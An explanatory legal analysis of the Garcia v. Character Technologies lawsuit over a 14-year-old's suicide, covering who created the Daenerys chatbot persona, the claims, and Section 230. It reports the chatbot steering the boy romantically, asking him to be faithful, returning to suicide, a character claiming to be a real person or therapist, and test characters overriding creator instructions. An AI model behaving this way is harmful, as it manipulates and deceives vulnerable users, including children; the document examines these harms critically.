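# Who created the "Daenerys Targaryen" chatbot in the Sewell Setzer case, and why it matters for liability

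## Who made the character, and what the first reports said

Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app, says a user made the "Daenerys Targaryen" chatbot in the Sewell Setzer case. The company's software wrote the chatbot's messages. Some accounts don't distinguish between creating the character and writing its messages, so readers may believe the company did both.

Setzer was a ninth grader from Orlando, Florida. He started using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday, and died by suicide on February 28, 2024. The app lets people talk to "characters", chatbot personas that may be based on a celebrity or fictional figure, or be wholly invented. Most of the characters Setzer talked to had names from "Game of Thrones", the HBO fantasy series, and he became deeply attached to the one named after Daenerys Targaryen, one of the show's leads.

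His mother, Megan Garcia, who is a lawyer, sued in federal court in Florida on October 22, 2024. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (Garcia, 2024) named Character Technologies as the main defendant. It also named the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google, which had licensed the company's technology; and Google's parent, Alphabet.

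### How a user makes a character

Authorship is in question because the app offers both ready-made characters and millions made by users. VentureBeat's *Character AI clamps down following teen user suicide, but users are revolting* (2024) puts the number of custom characters at 18 million, citing Online Marketing Rockstars. In March 2025 the company told Nolan that users were creating hundreds of thousands of new characters every day (*A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*, 2025).

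Making one takes no programming. Garcia's lawyers describe the process in the complaint, largely from the company's own help pages. The user fills in a short form:

1. The name. A well-known name can steer the replies by itself, especially if the user writes little else. The complaint's example is a character called "Albert Einstein".
2. The tagline, a single line that tells other users who the character is.
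3. The description, which gives up to 500 characters of further detail.
4. The greeting, the message that opens a chat. If the creator leaves it blank, the app prompts the other person to speak first.
5. The definition, by far the roomiest field. It accepts any text, but creators mostly use it for sample dialogue, each line consisting of a speaker's name, a colon and the words spoken. The company's guide warns that this field is the hardest one to understand.
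6. The visibility setting. Everyone can chat with a public character, only people with the link can chat with an unlisted one, and only the creator can chat with a private one.

The creator's only other options are to add a picture and choose a voice. Of the text the creator writes, only the greeting appears in the conversation as the character's words.

The replies come from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. It bases each reply on what the character's creator typed, the conversation so far, and what it learned in training. The person chatting can also add a "persona", a description of who they are supposed to be. Setzer used several, including one called Daenero. Replies from the Daenerys character address him by that name, so a stranger filling in the form months earlier could not have written them.

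The creator's text therefore influences a reply but does not dictate it. Garcia's lawyers stress that such models are probabilistic, so nobody can guarantee that a character will follow its creator's instructions. They also argue that patterns in the training data influence replies more than anything the creator enters. It is hard to say how far that holds for the Daenerys character. Her name is at least as recognizable to a model trained on internet text as many historical ones, so a creator could probably have typed the name, left the other fields almost empty, and still got a passable Daenerys. The creator could also have written pages of sample dialogue. Without the definition, an outsider cannot tell how much of the character's manner its creator asked for.

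The company's interface distinguishes text written by a character's creator from text generated by the model. If a creator writes a greeting, the app shows the creator's user name beside it, and the company tells creators it does this "since the system did not generate this text". The model generates everything after the greeting, unless the person chatting edits a reply.

According to the company's FAQ, creators also cannot see what their characters write to other people. They can see only how many people have chatted with a character. If a stranger made the Daenerys character, that person could not have read the messages it sent to Setzer or noticed that he was 14.

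### The evidence that a user made it

The statement about who created the bot comes from one sentence in a New York Times column by Kevin Roose. The column, published in October 2024 just as Garcia was filing suit, was the first major report on the case. In a passage about users who build unlicensed versions of fictional characters, Roose added in parentheses that, according to the company, the bot "was created by a user, without permission from HBO or other rights holders". The company also told him that it removes bots that violate copyright when people report them.

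That claim comes from the company, and Roose paraphrases it without naming a creator or citing a record. The company also had something to gain from it. The claim blamed a user for any copyright violation, and Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what others post, gives a service a reason to say somebody else is the author. But few parties were better placed to know. The company runs the accounts, and after Roose contacted it, it examined Setzer's account closely enough to report that someone, presumably Setzer, had edited some of the replies.

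The complaint also lists chats with Aegon, Viserys and Rhaenyra Targaryen and with a teacher called Mrs. Barnes, but in its answer to Roose, the company said only who made the Daenerys character.

Garcia's complaint does not identify the Daenerys character's creator either. Her lawyers attached, as Exhibit A, what they call a full transcript of an interaction between Setzer and the character. The app shows a creator's user name beside the greeting, so a transcript that includes the top of a chat could show that name. The complaint itself uses the chats as evidence of what the character wrote to Setzer. Her lawyers had little need to identify the creator, since they argue that the company controls every character, ready-made or custom, so their silence is weak evidence in either direction.

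Garcia (2025) attached several later court papers to *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, her September statement to a US Senate subcommittee. One is the judge's May 2025 order on the defendants' request to end the case early. Its summary of the facts describes the app's default characters and the custom ones that users make, but does not identify the Daenerys character as either.

In a brief of September 8, 2025, opposing Shazeer's attempt to get out of the case, the family's lawyers wrote that Setzer himself "created characters" and that these characters produced the harmful messages. They cited the first attachment to the original complaint, testimony from De Freitas, and spreadsheets filed with the court. The first attachment is very likely Exhibit A, the Daenerys transcript. If the lawyers meant the citation exactly, Setzer was the user who made the Daenerys character.

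This sentence is limited evidence because it names no character, and the lawyers may have used "created" loosely to mean starting a chat. It appears in the background section of a brief about whether a Florida court has power over Shazeer, a question that didn't depend on who had created which character. The lawyers also cited three sources at once, any of which might concern other characters. Still, the brief is consistent with what the company told Roose, which was only that "a user" had made the character. That user could have been a stranger or Setzer himself.

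The company's public posts do not establish who created the character. On October 23, 2024, the day after Garcia sued, VentureBeat quoted a company blog post announcing that it had "recently removed a group of Characters that have been flagged as violative" and that users would also lose their chat histories with those characters. The post did not mention Setzer or Daenerys, but a paying subscriber complained on Reddit that all their Targaryen chats had vanished.

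In *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They're Not Coming Back*, the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré later found that characters based on Daenerys were among the hardest hit. When she asked the company about the missing fan characters, it replied with a statement about how it moderates "user-created Characters" and follows copyright law. It did not say whether a rights holder had asked for the removals.

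Neither report establishes that the character Setzer used was among those deleted. It probably was, given how many versions of Daenerys disappeared, but the deletions were inconsistent. For instance, most characters named "Sirius Black", after the "Harry Potter" figure, disappeared, while one called "Sirius Orion Black" kept working. Deletion also affects the question of authorship, because nobody outside the company can open a deleted character and look for a user name beside the greeting.

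On balance, the evidence favors the company's account. The app relied on user-made characters, and a persona borrowed from HBO without permission is the sort of character fans make. Nearly a year into the lawsuit, when they had the chat records, the family's own lawyers wrote about characters that a user had created. But the evidence includes neither the creator's name nor confirmation from any source other than the company.

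### How other accounts put it

Some later writers repeated the point from Roose's column. Tubefilter's *Chatbot company Character.AI faces lawsuit over 14-year-old's death* calls the bot "user-created". VentureBeat called it a "custom" chatbot, the word it uses for characters that users make. Angela Yang wrote in NBC News's *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen's suicide* that the app offers "premade or user-created" characters, but she did not say which kind this one was.

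Other accounts use wording that suggests that the company was the creator. Gizmodo's *It Talked About Kidnapping Me* says the family is suing "the AI company that created it", meaning the chatbot the boy had grown attached to. The free-speech group FIRE filed a brief supporting the company's request for an early appeal, so it had no motive to exaggerate the company's role. Yet FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* introduces a "Game of Thrones-inspired AI chatbot" and in the next sentence calls Character Technologies "the chatbot's developer". Writing for the National Constitution Center, Scott Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, refers to "chatbots created by Character.AI" and in the next sentence explains that the company's technology lets people create their own.

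All three phrasings are defensible. "Chatbot" can mean the program that generates the answers, which Character Technologies built. It can also mean the persona, which is how a reader who has just been told about a Daenerys chatbot will naturally take it. The company adds to the confusion by calling users who make characters "Developers", as Garcia's lawyers point out. In the company's terms, the developer of the Daenerys character was whoever filled in the form to create it.

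These six accounts were chosen for their wording, so they cannot show how common it is to misread the reports as saying that company staff wrote the persona. Three of the accounts allow that reading, but none of the three states it. It was not hard to find out who created the persona at the time, since Gizmodo's article came out the day after the Times column and refers to that column.

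## What the lawsuit blamed the company for

The *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) treats the whole app as a product and blames the company for how it designed that product, for offering it to children and for not warning their parents. Garcia's case therefore did not depend on the company having written the Daenerys persona. Who wrote the persona could affect a few of the eleven claims, mostly in minor ways.

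### The eleven claims

The table groups claims that rest on the same conduct.

| Claim | What the company allegedly did | Does the persona's author matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design defect | Released an app with a design that endangered children | Very little |
| Failure to warn (one claim in strict liability, one in negligence) | Gave children and parents no adequate warning | No |
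| Negligent design | Took too little care over the design | Slightly, because it bears on what the company could foresee |
| Negligence per se | Broke laws against sexual communication with minors | Less than who wrote the sexual messages |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Passed chatbots off as real people and as therapists | Yes, for labels that users typed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Launched without safeguards and targeted children | No |
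| Unjust enrichment | Profited from Setzer's subscription and personal data | No |
| Wrongful death, survivor action and loss of consortium (three claims) | Caused the death through the conduct above | Only as far as it matters to the other claims |

The last three claims mainly concern who can recover money and for what. Loss of consortium, for instance, is a parent's claim for losing a child's companionship.

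A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Under strict liability, the maker of such a product can owe damages even if it was careful. Garcia's lawyers say the company trained its model on data full of sexual and toxic material, then made the software seem human. They point to the hesitations in its replies ("Uhm") and to the three dots that appear as if it were typing. They also list designs the company could have used instead, including an adults-only app, parental controls, better tools for reporting harm, and a compulsory subscription fee to keep children out. Each would have protected Setzer to the same extent no matter who created the persona.

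More drastically, the lawyers also say the company could have built a model that never used the word "I" or told personal anecdotes. Such a model could hardly play Daenerys or any other character, so this part of the design claim is an objection to lifelike personas in general, including the company's own.

The warning claims have even less to do with the persona, because a character's creator doesn't control the app's age rating or safety warnings. According to the complaint, app stores listed Character.AI as suitable for children 12 and older until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17. Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.

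The company displayed a line above each chat saying that everything the characters say is made up. Garcia's lawyers call it too small to notice, and they say characters contradicted it by insisting they were human. Roose wrote that Setzer knew "Dany" wasn't a real person, while the complaint alleges he was too immature to understand that. If Roose is right, the claim is weaker but still has some force, because someone who knows he is talking to software can still become dependent on it, and Garcia had never heard of that danger.

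Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what the company could foresee. The company could argue that it could not have known what one creator among millions would type. Garcia's lawyers respond that the harmful chats were foreseeable from how the model works and its training data, whatever a creator wrote. They also quote Shazeer saying that the company wanted to get the technology to customers fast and "let people figure out what it's good for".

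In the negligence per se claim, the lawyers argue that breaking a law meant to protect children is negligent in itself. Their main example is a Florida statute on child exploitation and computer pornography. This claim concerns sexual messages to a minor, so it matters who wrote them, and some may not have come from the model.

A creator's words matter most to the claim of deceptive practices. The lawyers accuse the company of representing characters labeled "Psychologist" or "Therapist" as working like human professionals. Setzer talked to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. If a user typed the character's label, the company could reply that the user made the false statement. At one point the lawyers call the therapist character "ShaneCBA", which looks very much like a creator's user name, but they do not discuss the implications.

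A better example is "Mental Health Helper", which the app recommended to a test account registered to a 13-year-old. When the tester asked if it was a real doctor, it replied that it was a real person and not a bot. The model generated that answer. The character's creator might have asked for such answers in the definition, but the company still chose to feature the character.

### The argument that the company controls every character

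Garcia's lawyers acknowledge that users make characters. They describe the characters as the company's language model with "added context provided by other customers", and argue that adding context doesn't give a user control.

The lawyers argue, roughly, that everything a character says apart from the greeting is the company's own content. They reason that the company trains the model and sets limits that no creator can lift, while a creator's text is only one input, which the model may not follow. They add that the creator never sees the resulting chats, whereas the company can see them and can change how the model behaves.

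The facts in this argument mostly come from the company's own help pages and are hard to dispute, but the conclusion is less secure. In one heading of the complaint, the lawyers say that the company "solely" programs and controls the characters, yet a few paragraphs later they accept that a creator's input "will influence how the model responds". That influence falls well short of control, but a creator can presumably make a character more affectionate by filling its definition with affectionate sample dialogue.

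The claims don't depend on the word "solely", however. For most of them, it is enough that the company had final control over the chatbot. It could retrain the model, filter replies, keep children out or remove a character, while a creator could only write a character description, which the model might not follow. The model's unpredictability doesn't help the company much either, because Garcia's complaint is that the company gave children a program whose replies it could not predict.

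### The "Beth Dutton" and "Maggie Lawson" tests

To support the control argument, the lawyers had someone create characters with explicit instructions and check whether the model followed them. In June 2024, about four months after Setzer's death, a person the complaint calls Test User 1 opened an account, gave an age of 13 and created three characters.

The first was Beth Dutton, a character in the television drama "Yellowstone". The tester filled in all the text fields and included an instruction that Beth "would never kiss or be sexual with anyone". After a few exchanges, the model wrote a reply in which Beth kissed the tester.

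The second, Maggie Lawson, was a defender of the Montana countryside who hated telling stories. According to both her description and her definition, she would refuse to tell one. The tester asked for a story about Montana and got one immediately.

The third character, "Clean Talker", had instructions never to curse. When the tester asked it for a list of curse words, it supplied them. When the tester asked again in a new chat, the model resisted at first but still produced some expletives.

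Garcia's lawyers blame the kiss on sexual material in the training data. For the other two failures, they point out that developers train models to be agreeable, so a direct request from the person chatting can outweigh the creator's instructions.

These tests are small. The lawyers say their testing took about two hours, and they don't report how often the model obeyed an instruction. They were working for one side of the case, so they had good reason to pick the most striking failures. Clean Talker is the only one of the three that they describe running twice, and its two chats went differently, so a single chat is weak evidence of how a character usually behaves. The company may also have changed the model between February and June.

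The tests of all three characters also involved prohibitions. They show that the model could break a rule about what a character must not do, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it would follow a definition that invited a behavior, for example by describing Daenerys as loving and possessive. If her creator wrote something like that, the model may simply have followed it.

Even as a single example, the Beth Dutton result shows that romance could appear in a chat when the creator had forbidden it. So the romantic messages Setzer received are not evidence that the creator of the Daenerys character asked for them.

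A second tester opened an account in August 2024, again as a 13-year-old, and talked to characters that the app recommended. In one chat that turned sexual, the tester typed 80 words and the model produced 4,135. The lawyers cite this as evidence that the company's software drives such conversations. It is fairly good evidence that a child doesn't have to do much to keep one going.

Another transcript from that session is more awkward for the lawyers, because its opening message already sets up a suggestive scene, and the lawyers themselves say the opening message is the one thing a creator writes. If a user made that character, the user wrote the premise, the model wrote the rest, and the company recommended the character to someone who had given their age as 13.

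Roose, who had no stake in the lawsuit's outcome, used his own account to recreate many of the same kinds of conversation that Setzer had, including chats about depression and self-harm, without triggering any safety message. He doesn't say how many conversations he tried or which characters he used.

### The edited messages

The app lets users rewrite a character's replies, which complicates the claim that the model wrote everything after the greeting. It marks rewritten replies as "edited", a label Michigan Public (2024) also described in its report on a later lawsuit against the company.

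The company told Roose that some of the character's replies had been edited, presumably by Setzer, including some of the more sexual and graphic ones. Roose added that most of the messages Setzer received from characters were not edited.

The company was blunter with CBS News. In *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said that the user had rewritten replies "in a number of instances" to make them explicit. He added that the most sexually graphic replies "were not originated by the Character, and were instead written by the user".

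This claim is stronger than the one in Roose's column. It omits "presumably" and refers to "the most" graphic replies rather than "some of" the more graphic ones. Ruoti gave no figure, and CBS News does not report seeing the messages.

Garcia's lawyers had already noted in the complaint that the word "edited" appears under some replies in the chats they could open, and that they could not tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful than the replacements. They expected the company to have the originals. As far as they knew, nobody had altered the replies in the complaint's screenshots, except where the label appears.

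The three accounts are reasonably consistent. Setzer probably rewrote some replies, some of those were among the most explicit, and the model wrote most of the rest. Finding out how many he changed, or what the model had first written, would require the company's records, which have largely not been made public. Garcia told the Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see some of her son's last messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets, though her lawyers had read them.

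The edits matter most to the negligence per se claim, because the company can hardly have sent Setzer a sexual message that he wrote himself. They may also have affected messages he didn't write, because an explicit edit becomes part of the conversation the model works from and would probably make the next reply more explicit. The company's statements to Roose and CBS News concern only sexual replies. The company did not say in either statement that Setzer had rewritten the replies about suicide, which are central to the wrongful death claim. The edits also don't affect whether the app should have been open to a 14-year-old.

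### The case for the company, and the reply

The best defense based on authorship is that the company provided a tool for writing fiction and its users supplied the story. A user, possibly Setzer himself, based a character on Daenerys, who comes from a drama full of sex and violence, and may have written a definition that called for romance. If someone else made the character, Setzer still picked it from the millions available. He gave himself names from the same fictional world, such as Jaeden Targaryen, stayed in role for months, and rewrote replies to make them more explicit.

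Some of the chats support this. The judge's May 2025 order, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, quotes one with the Rhaenyra Targaryen character. Setzer's first message sets up the family relationship between the characters, and he and the model then take turns making the scene more romantic. But the order also quotes a chat in which the Daenerys character asks him to promise to be faithful and to ignore other women. Nothing he says in the quoted lines prompts this request, so the model was steering the role-play too.

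The company instead based its main defense in court on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. According to FIRE, the company argued in its motion to dismiss that the amendment bars the suit altogether.

Garcia's lawyers replied to the defendants on March 21, 2025. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, they wrote that the issue "is not simply" what the chatbot sent to Setzer, but that the defendants had designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would send such messages.

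That reply greatly weakens the authorship defense. A teenager who flirts with a chatbot is using a role-playing app in an entirely predictable way, and the lawyers say that Setzer mentioned his age in his chats. The company also had some ability to intervene. During the second tester's session, a notice appeared eight times saying that a reply had broken the company's guidelines, but the conversation continued each time. The company's software could therefore recognize at least some of this material.

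The defense still has some merit on causation, the question of whether the company's design or something else led to the harm. A jury might have given weight to Setzer's own part in the role-play, or to a character definition that described a possessive lover. If Setzer made the character, he had more control over its themes than if he had found it ready-made. But that would also mean no stranger was involved, which would leave only the company and a 14-year-old boy to blame.

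### What the amended complaints changed

Garcia amended the complaint twice, and neither revision seems to have shifted the case toward the persona's author. She first amended it in November 2024, after the court asked for more information to establish whether the case belonged in federal court. Law360's *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son’s Suicide* (2024) reports that she responded with details of Google's citizenship. This version kept the control argument. In the judge's summary of it, a creator's input influences a custom character, but the character relies "primarily" on the company's programming and training data. "Primarily" is more careful than "solely", though the wording may be the judge's own.

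Garcia filed the second amended complaint on July 1, 2025, after the judge had dismissed some claims and let others proceed. A footnote in Shazeer's August 2025 motion lists the main changes: the new complaint added Setzer's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a plaintiff, dropped Alphabet as a defendant, and removed the claims that the judge had dismissed or the parties had agreed to withdraw. Ten claims remained.

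MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025) says that the amended complaint gave more detail about the app's technical design and added claims that Google had aided and abetted the company. Two months later, in their brief opposing Shazeer's motion, the family's lawyers still described Character.AI as a defective product that the company had designed and promoted. They also wrote in the brief that Setzer had "created characters", and evidently saw no conflict between the two statements.

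## How Section 230 would apply to a character made by a user

The fact that a user made the Daenerys character could matter most under Section 230, which protects an online service only from liability for information that somebody else provided. The law would probably have protected Character Technologies from claims over text that a user typed into the character form, but probably not from claims over the replies that the company's model generated, which are at the center of Garcia's case.

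### What the law says

Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of "any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The protection extends to claims under state law, the kind Garcia brought.

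Courts usually break this down into three things that a defendant must show:

1. It provides an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Another information content provider supplied that information.

Character Technologies would easily meet the first requirement, since the definition covers almost any service that gives many people access to a server. The second depends on what the plaintiff says the company did wrong, and only the third depends on who wrote what.

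The words "in whole or in part" make the third requirement hard to meet for text with several contributors. If the company helped create a message, it is a provider of that message, even if a user is one too. A company can be just the host of one sentence and a provider of the next, so a court has to look at each piece of text separately.

Whether a stranger or Setzer himself created the character makes little difference here, because courts have generally read "another" to mean anyone other than the service, including the person who is suing.

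### The material contribution test

The leading case on shared authorship is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2008. The website, which matched people looking for roommates, made them state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings to show them. Housing groups said this was illegal discrimination.

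The court held that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by writing the questions and requiring answers. But the site also had an open box for additional comments, where some users wrote discriminatory things of their own accord. Section 230 protected the site from liability for those comments because it had supplied only a blank space.

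The form for making a character is much more like Roommates.com's comments box than its questionnaire. The company supplies empty fields, and the creator decides whether to describe a dragon queen or a math tutor. The comparison no longer holds once the chat begins, because Roommates.com did not write new comments based on what its users had entered.

### One chat, piece by piece

The table compares a chat with a Daenerys character made by a user, as the company says it was, with a hypothetical chat in which the company's staff made the character.

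| Text | Who provided it, if a user made the character | Section 230 defense in that case | If the company had made the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and definition | The creator | Strong | No defense |
| Greeting | The creator | Strong | No defense |
| Reply generated by the model | The company, perhaps together with the creator and Setzer | Weak | Slightly weaker |
| Reply edited by Setzer | Setzer, for the words he typed | Strong for those words | No change |
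| Setzer's own messages | Setzer | Strong, but of little use | No change |

The creator typed the character's name and definition, so Section 230 would probably bar a claim based on those words alone. This could help the company against the deceptive practices claim over labels such as "Therapist", but much less with the rest of the case, because Garcia did not sue over the wording of a definition.

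The app passes on a creator's greeting unchanged, much as a social network shows a post, so the Section 230 defense is strong here too. The defense is weaker if the company recommended the character. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. The Fourth Circuit was more favorable to platforms in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), where it treated Facebook's ranking of posts as part of publishing them.

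The Section 230 defense is difficult to make for replies the chatbot generated, such as the Daenerys character's request that Setzer stay faithful to her. The creator's definition of the character and Setzer's earlier messages may have influenced that request, but the company would still have to persuade a court that it was not responsible for the message even "in part".

The character's definition could improve the company's chances under Section 230. If the creator had typed that line as sample dialogue and the model had repeated it, the company could argue that it had only passed on the creator's words. A definition that only called Daenerys "loving" would help far less, because the model would still have generated the specific words. When a model does not follow its instructions, as in the Beth Dutton test, the creator can hardly be the source of the offending reply.

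Where Setzer edited a reply, the company has a good defense for the words he substituted for the model's. That defense would not cover the parts he left unchanged, or the model's next reply, even if his edit influenced it.

The company is not the publisher or speaker of Setzer's messages. But Garcia's lawyers use them mainly as evidence, for example that he had mentioned his age and that the chatbot kept returning to suicide after he had raised it. Section 230 limits what a company can be liable for, but it does not stop a plaintiff from using a user's messages to show what the company could have known.

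If company staff had written the persona, Character Technologies would lose its Section 230 defense for the name, definition and greeting. It also could not argue that an outside creator had shaped the replies, though it could still argue that Setzer's messages had. The model would have generated the replies in either case, so the user's authorship helps the company fairly little with the messages that matter most.

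### Claims about the company's own design

A company cannot use Section 230 against a claim that does not treat it as a publisher or speaker. The best-known example is *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2021. Snapchat had a filter that showed the user's speed. After three young men died in a high-speed car crash, the parents of two of them sued, arguing that the filter encouraged dangerous driving.

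The court let the suit go ahead. It reasoned that the parents were treating Snap as the designer of a product, and that Snap could have made the app safer without changing anything its users posted. The parents did not need to show that Snap had written anyone's message.

Much of Garcia's case fits this reasoning. Character Technologies could have checked ages, offered parental controls or given clearer warnings without changing any user's character definition. Her complaint that the chatbot sent sexual messages fits less well, because it concerns the content of the chats.

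In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman rejects the distinction between design and content. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are part of a developer's expression. He has a point about the sexual messages, because a filter that blocks them is a design feature whose only purpose is to control content. His objection is weaker for a warning to parents, which the company could give regardless of what the characters say.

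Courts have struggled to draw this line. In 2023 the federal judge handling a large group of lawsuits over social media addiction allowed claims about missing parental controls and weak age checks, but held that Section 230 barred others, including those about endless feeds. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by a teenager who was abused by adults he met on the dating app. It held that his design claims would in effect require Grindr to police what its users communicated.

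A magistrate judge in the same Florida district as Garcia's case had reasoned differently in *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024). The magistrate judge wrote that the plaintiff was challenging Grindr's own choices, such as not using age detection tools, and not its users' communications. The May 2025 order in Garcia's case quotes this passage. The reasoning was only a recommendation to the trial judge, and the parties ended the case before the trial judge had adopted it.

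Both Grindr cases involved harm by other users of the app, whereas no other person took part in Setzer's chats. Even if a court decided that Garcia was treating Character Technologies as a publisher, the company would still have to show that someone else had provided the generated replies.

The Eleventh Circuit, whose published decisions bind federal trial courts in Florida, has given little guidance on either point. In *Almeida v. Amazon.com* (2006), it noted that most appeals courts read Section 230 broadly, but decided the case on other grounds. Its unpublished decision in *Dowbenko v. Google* (2014) protected Google against a defamation claim over search results, and *M.H. v. Omegle.com* (2024) largely concerned an exception for sex trafficking claims. A Florida judge would probably have relied heavily on rulings from elsewhere, including *Roommates.com* and *Lemmon*, though they would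 not have been binding.

### Whether the law covers generated text

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the lawmakers who wrote Section 230, both said in 2023 that it should not protect companies when their AI tools generate unlawful content. Their view carries some weight, but courts interpret the words Congress passed, and lawmakers' statements decades later are weak evidence of what those words meant in 1996.

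The wording of Section 230 better supports the view that it does not protect chatbot output. Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that such output falls outside the law because the program composes it instead of quoting somebody else. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during the 2023 hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*. Section 230 covers software that picks, analyzes or digests content, and Gorsuch observed that AI that writes poetry goes beyond that. His remark was part of a question from the bench, and the Court did not decide the issue.

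In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argued that a system that mostly extracts passages from other people's documents has a better claim to Section 230 protection than one that generates new text. A role-playing character is closer to the second kind.

Jess Miers, a lawyer then working for a technology industry group, made the opposing case in a 2023 Techdirt essay. She argued that a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that it resembles search tools that courts already protect. There is some precedent in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), where the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not liable for an automatically produced search snippet that placed a man's name next to words from an unrelated child indecency case.

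Google's software created a misleading impression in that case, but every word in the snippet came from someone else's web page. Most of the Daenerys character's replies were not copied from someone else in this way. Miers's argument is stronger when a user asks a chatbot to write a specific lie about a neighbor, because the user has then supplied what makes the text harmful. Setzer supplied some of the romance in his chats, but the model also introduced demands that he had not supplied.

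The fact that the model learned everything from other people's writing is not enough to make all its output theirs. A newspaper columnist also learned to write by reading other people, and no one would say that those people provided the column.

In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), an Australian businessman sued over scam ads that used his likeness. Before Garcia sued, a federal judge in California declined to dismiss his suit under Section 230, because Meta's advertising tools might have contributed materially to what made the ads unlawful. The case is only a partial guide to chatbots, because the scammers had started the process of creating the ads.

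Lawmakers have proposed bills to settle the matter. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one in 2023 to remove Section 230 protection from claims over generative AI, but an attempt to pass it that December failed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) describes a later bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers. In December 2025, Durbin and Lindsey Graham proposed repealing Section 230 after two years. A company could cite these bills as evidence that existing law already protects it, but the evidence is weak because lawmakers also propose bills to remove doubt about what the law means.

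### What Garcia pleaded and what the company argued

Garcia's lawyers prepared for a Section 230 defense from the start. In paragraph 20 of the original complaint, Garcia says that the app is not social media and "does not operate through the exchange of third-party content". In paragraph 21 she calls the company an information content provider, citing subsection (f)(3), and says that her claims arise from its own activities. In paragraph 159 she says that Setzer's injury did not arise from third parties or their content on the platform.

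Paragraph 20 is too sweeping, because the app lets people share the characters they make. Paragraph 21 is a legal conclusion, which a judge doesn't have to accept as true even early in the case. It also describes the company as a whole, while a court would want to know who provided each message. The lawyers' factual account of how the app produces replies is more useful support.

When Roose first reported the case, he wrote that lawsuits over defective design "may fare better" against AI companies than they had against social media companies, because the content on an AI platform is created by the platform itself "rather than by users".

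Red Sky Alliance's *AI Chatbot Issues & the 1st Amendment* notes that the company's January 2025 motion to dismiss does not raise Section 230, and adds that the law's application to chatbot output is far from settled. According to Clay Calvert's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025), the motion rests mainly on the First Amendment, users' right to receive speech, and the claim that the app is not a product.

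Social media companies often make the opposite choice. In the case that led to the *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*, TikTok, Google and related companies argued Section 230 first and the First Amendment as an alternative. Their services mostly show videos that users uploaded, so they can much more easily identify another provider of the content.

Calvert points out that an argument about users' right to receive speech lets a court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking. A Section 230 defense would have made that question hard to avoid, because the company would have needed to name someone else as the provider of the replies. The company could have made both arguments in the alternative, but the Section 230 defense would be in tension with the First Amendment argument if the company also claimed the replies as its own expression.

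Garcia's side also took two positions that seem to conflict but are compatible. Her lawyer Matthew Bergman told Bloomberg Government that once a chatbot has some rough parameters, "it's on its own", while the complaint holds the company responsible for creating what the chatbot writes. A company can be responsible for text its machine produces without having meant to express anything in particular.

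Leaving Section 230 out of the motion did not necessarily mean giving it up. A brief by the appellate law firm Gupta Wessler (2026) describes it as an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to raise. Under federal procedure, a defendant can generally do that in its answer, the formal response to a complaint, even after leaving the defense out of a motion to dismiss.

In October 2025, about nine months after the motion, Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases. The report is good evidence that Character Technologies had not argued the defense by then, but weaker evidence that the company had not reserved it, because answers to complaints often briefly list defenses that the parties never argue.

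The following month, OpenAI did cite Section 230 among its defenses against a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI cannot argue that a stranger wrote the chatbot's persona, so its defense depends much more directly on whether a user's prompts can make generated text someone else's information.

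## What the court decided, and how the case ended

The court never decided who made the Daenerys character. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims go ahead, and her reasons did not depend on whether a user or the company's staff had written the character. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, ten months before the planned trial, so no jury heard the evidence.

### What the May 2025 order covers

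Conway was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Her order for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) therefore addresses whether Garcia would have a case if she could prove them, and it contains no findings about what happened.

This limits the value, in later cases, of the order's statement that custom characters "rely primarily on Character A.I.'s programming and training data". Conway was summarizing Garcia's amended complaint rather than giving the court's own view of who controls a user-made character, and the company could have disputed the point at trial.

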